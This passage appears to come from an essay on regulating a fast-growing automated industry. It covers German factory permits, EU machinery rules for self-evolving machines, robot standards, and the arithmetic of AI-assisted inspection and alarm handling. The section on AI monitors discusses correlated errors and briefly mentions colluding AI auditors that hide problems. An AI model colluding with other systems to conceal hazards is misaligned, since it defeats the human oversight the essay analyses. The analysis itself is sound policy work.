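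Tesla also started building a car factory near Berlin before it had full permission, but German law let it do so only at its own risk. If the state of Brandenburg had refused the final permit, Tesla would have had to tear the factory down and restore the land. The company cleared the first trees in February 2020 and planned to open the factory in July 2021, but Brandenburg didn't grant the final permit until March 2022. Before then, Tesla could build test cars but couldn't sell them.

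Tesla delivered the first cars to customers about 25 months after clearing the first trees, compared with just under 12 months after groundbreaking in Shanghai. Tesla caused some of the delay by adding a battery plant to its application partway through, which meant officials had to consult the public again. An industry whose AI kept improving its designs would often face this problem.

The German system had more effect because the factory couldn't earn anything until officials were satisfied. That gave Tesla a strong reason to answer their questions quickly, whereas xAI kept its data centre running throughout the dispute. A rule like Germany's would stop new plants from operating before inspectors approve them, though finished plants would sit idle while they waited. The rule works only where the company expects the government to enforce it.

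### Rules for machines that change themselves

For most machines, governments require the maker to show that a design is safe before selling it, rather than inspecting each machine. One assessment can then cover a million identical robots, which makes oversight very efficient as long as the robots stay the same.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation tries to deal with machines that don't. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. It covers machines that a company builds for its own use as well as those it sells, so a factory that made its own robots couldn't avoid it. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", it has some specific requirements:

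- The maker's risk assessment has to cover the ways in which the machine's behaviour is meant to change.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and space.
- Safety software has to record data about its decisions, and the records must be available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

An outside body has to assess any self-learning component that performs a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a press when it detects a hand.

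If someone alters a machine after it's sold in a way the maker didn't foresee, and the change creates a new hazard or increases an existing one, that person takes on all the maker's duties, including a full new assessment, according to the certification company Nemko. If an AI made the change, those duties would presumably fall to the factory's owner.

If a factory's AI made such a change every week and each assessment took three months, the factory could never run legally. Its suppliers would therefore want advance approval for as wide a range of changes as possible. The protection the regulation gives will depend on how wide a range the assessors accept. They could easily assess a robot that is allowed to adjust its grip within set limits, but would find it hard to assess one that is allowed to redesign its own arm.

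The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation so that, since 27 July 2026, the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery belong there instead of in the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* attributes the move to concern that the two laws might overlap. In *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, the testing company Intertek expects the European Commission to add the AI requirements through delegated acts, detailed rules that the law empowers it to write. The start date hasn't moved, so makers may have to prepare for requirements they haven't seen in full.

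Robots also have an international standard, ISO 10218, with one part for makers and another for the companies that install robots in factories. The 2025 revision specifies how reliable a robot's safety functions must be, includes requirements for robots that work close to people, and covers cyberattacks that could make a robot dangerous. The previous revision was in 2011, and an industry that doubled every year would grow about 16,000-fold in those 14 years.

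The standard suits arms that are bolted to the floor. An emergency stop usually makes such an arm safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby. A working group at ISO, the international standards body, has therefore been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Until makers have a settled way to stop these robots safely, factories will probably keep most of them away from people.

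These rules concern whether a machine might injure someone, not what it produces. A robot can meet every one of them while building parts for weapons, so good product safety would cover only a small part of human oversight.

### Inspection by sensors and AI

American regulators are starting to use AI. MSHA is developing headsets that use cameras to spot worn equipment and violations during inspections, and it is exploring AI-powered drones for hard-to-inspect places. It also wants to predict accidents from its past records so inspectors can look for the most likely hazards first. For 2027, OSHA has asked for about $6.5 million more for AI and data analysis, but $33 million less for federal enforcement than in 2026.

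Tools like these could help each inspector do more, within limits. MSHA's figures imply that its enforcement staff each spend about 425 hours a year inspecting mines, roughly a fifth of their working time. The rest presumably goes on travel, reports, investigations and management. If AI halved the time spent on that other work, staff could make about two thirds more visits. With the number of sites doubling every year, growth would cancel that gain in nine months. If AI eliminated the other work entirely, staff could make five times as many visits, but growth would cancel that gain in a little over two years.

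Inspection could keep up for longer if it didn't need a person at each site. Every new plant could come with cameras, power meters and an AI system that checks the readings, so monitoring would grow with the industry. A regulator might require this as a condition of the permit. Even simple sensors can be useful. The thermal pictures from Memphis let anyone see which turbines were hot without asking xAI.

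But the AI that checks the readings could miss the same problems the machine misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of dangerous changes. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given change only 0.25% of the time. If they were trained on similar data and make the same mistakes, both will miss it nearly 5% of the time, and adding a third monitor of the same kind will barely help.

AI models tend to make similar mistakes. In 2025 researchers including Elliot Kim compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The study used written questions and older models, so it is weak evidence of how often a factory monitor would fail. But it is a good reason not to count five AI monitors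 as five independent inspectors, especially if they are closely related to the AI that designed the plant. Christiano's colluding auditors are a more extreme case, because they know about the problem and hide it.

Physical measurements can provide a check that doesn't rely on AI. If a plant takes in 1,000 tonnes of steel and ships declared products containing 900, inspectors can ask where the other 100 went, even if they don't understand the process. Nuclear inspectors account for uranium in much the same way. Such accounting would work well against a factory that secretly made thousands of extra robots, but it wouldn't detect dangerous software in the robots the factory was supposed to make, because software doesn't change how much steel a robot contains.

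### Who answers the alarms?

Suppose AI monitors check 10,000 plants every day. On a typical day, one plant has a dangerous problem, and the monitors almost always notice it, but they also raise false alarms at 1% of the plants. Investigators then get about 101 alarms a day, of which one is real. If each alarm takes half a day to investigate, the work needs about 50 people.

That is far less work than visiting 10,000 plants. But after ten doublings there would be about ten million plants and 100,000 false alarms a day, which would need 50,000 investigators. The original 50 could keep up only if the monitors raised a thousandth as many false alarms per plant without missing more real problems. Automated inspection therefore keeps up only if its accuracy improves about as fast as the industry grows, or if people let other AI systems dismiss most of the alarms.

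People also cope badly with many alarms at once. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Industry guidance has since recommended an average of no more than about one alarm per operator every ten minutes.

Researchers who study remote control use a simple formula for how many machines one person can supervise:

N = 1 + (time a machine can run alone) / (time it needs attention)

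If a truck runs for four hours and then needs ten minutes of help, one person can handle 25 trucks, which happens to be the number each person handles in Australian mines. But that leaves the person no spare time. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested people who had to redirect simulated missiles in flight. They coped with 8 or 12 missiles at once but did noticeably worse with 16, and their performance suffered once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. If the truck controller were busy 70% of the time, they could handle 17 trucks.

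Problems also arrive together. Rain makes every road in a mine slippery at once, and a faulty software update could stop a thousand factories in the same minute. A team that can handle only the average number of alarms would then fall far behind when its judgement mattered most.

Quiet periods pose a different problem, because a very dependable monitor may leave people less able to catch its rare mistakes. In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to do several flight tasks while an automated system watched for engine faults. People noticed only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability kept changing.

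Regulators could counter this by hiding harmless faults in automated plants every month. Airport security similarly adds pictures of guns to X-ray images of ordinary bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they miss. The planted faults could do the same for investigators, and would show whether different monitors tend to miss the same things.

A plant could also stop automatically whenever a monitor raises an alarm. With false alarms on 1% of days, each plant would stop three or four times a year. If each stop lasted four hours, the plant would lose less than 0.2% of its output. A blast furnace would need a gentler response than an automatic stop.

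Much more production would be lost if plants had to stay closed until a person had investigated. Suppose there were 10,000 plants, 1% of those running had an alarm each day, and investigators could clear 50 alarms a day. At first, about 100 plants would stop each day, so a queue would form. It would stop growing only when the number of plants still running had fallen to 5,000, which would set off 50 alarms a day. Building more plants would then only lengthen the queue. Industry could grow no faster than people could investigate alarms, unless the monitors became more accurate. Owners would have equally strong reasons to pay for more investigators and better monitors and to lobby for permission to restart before an investigation.
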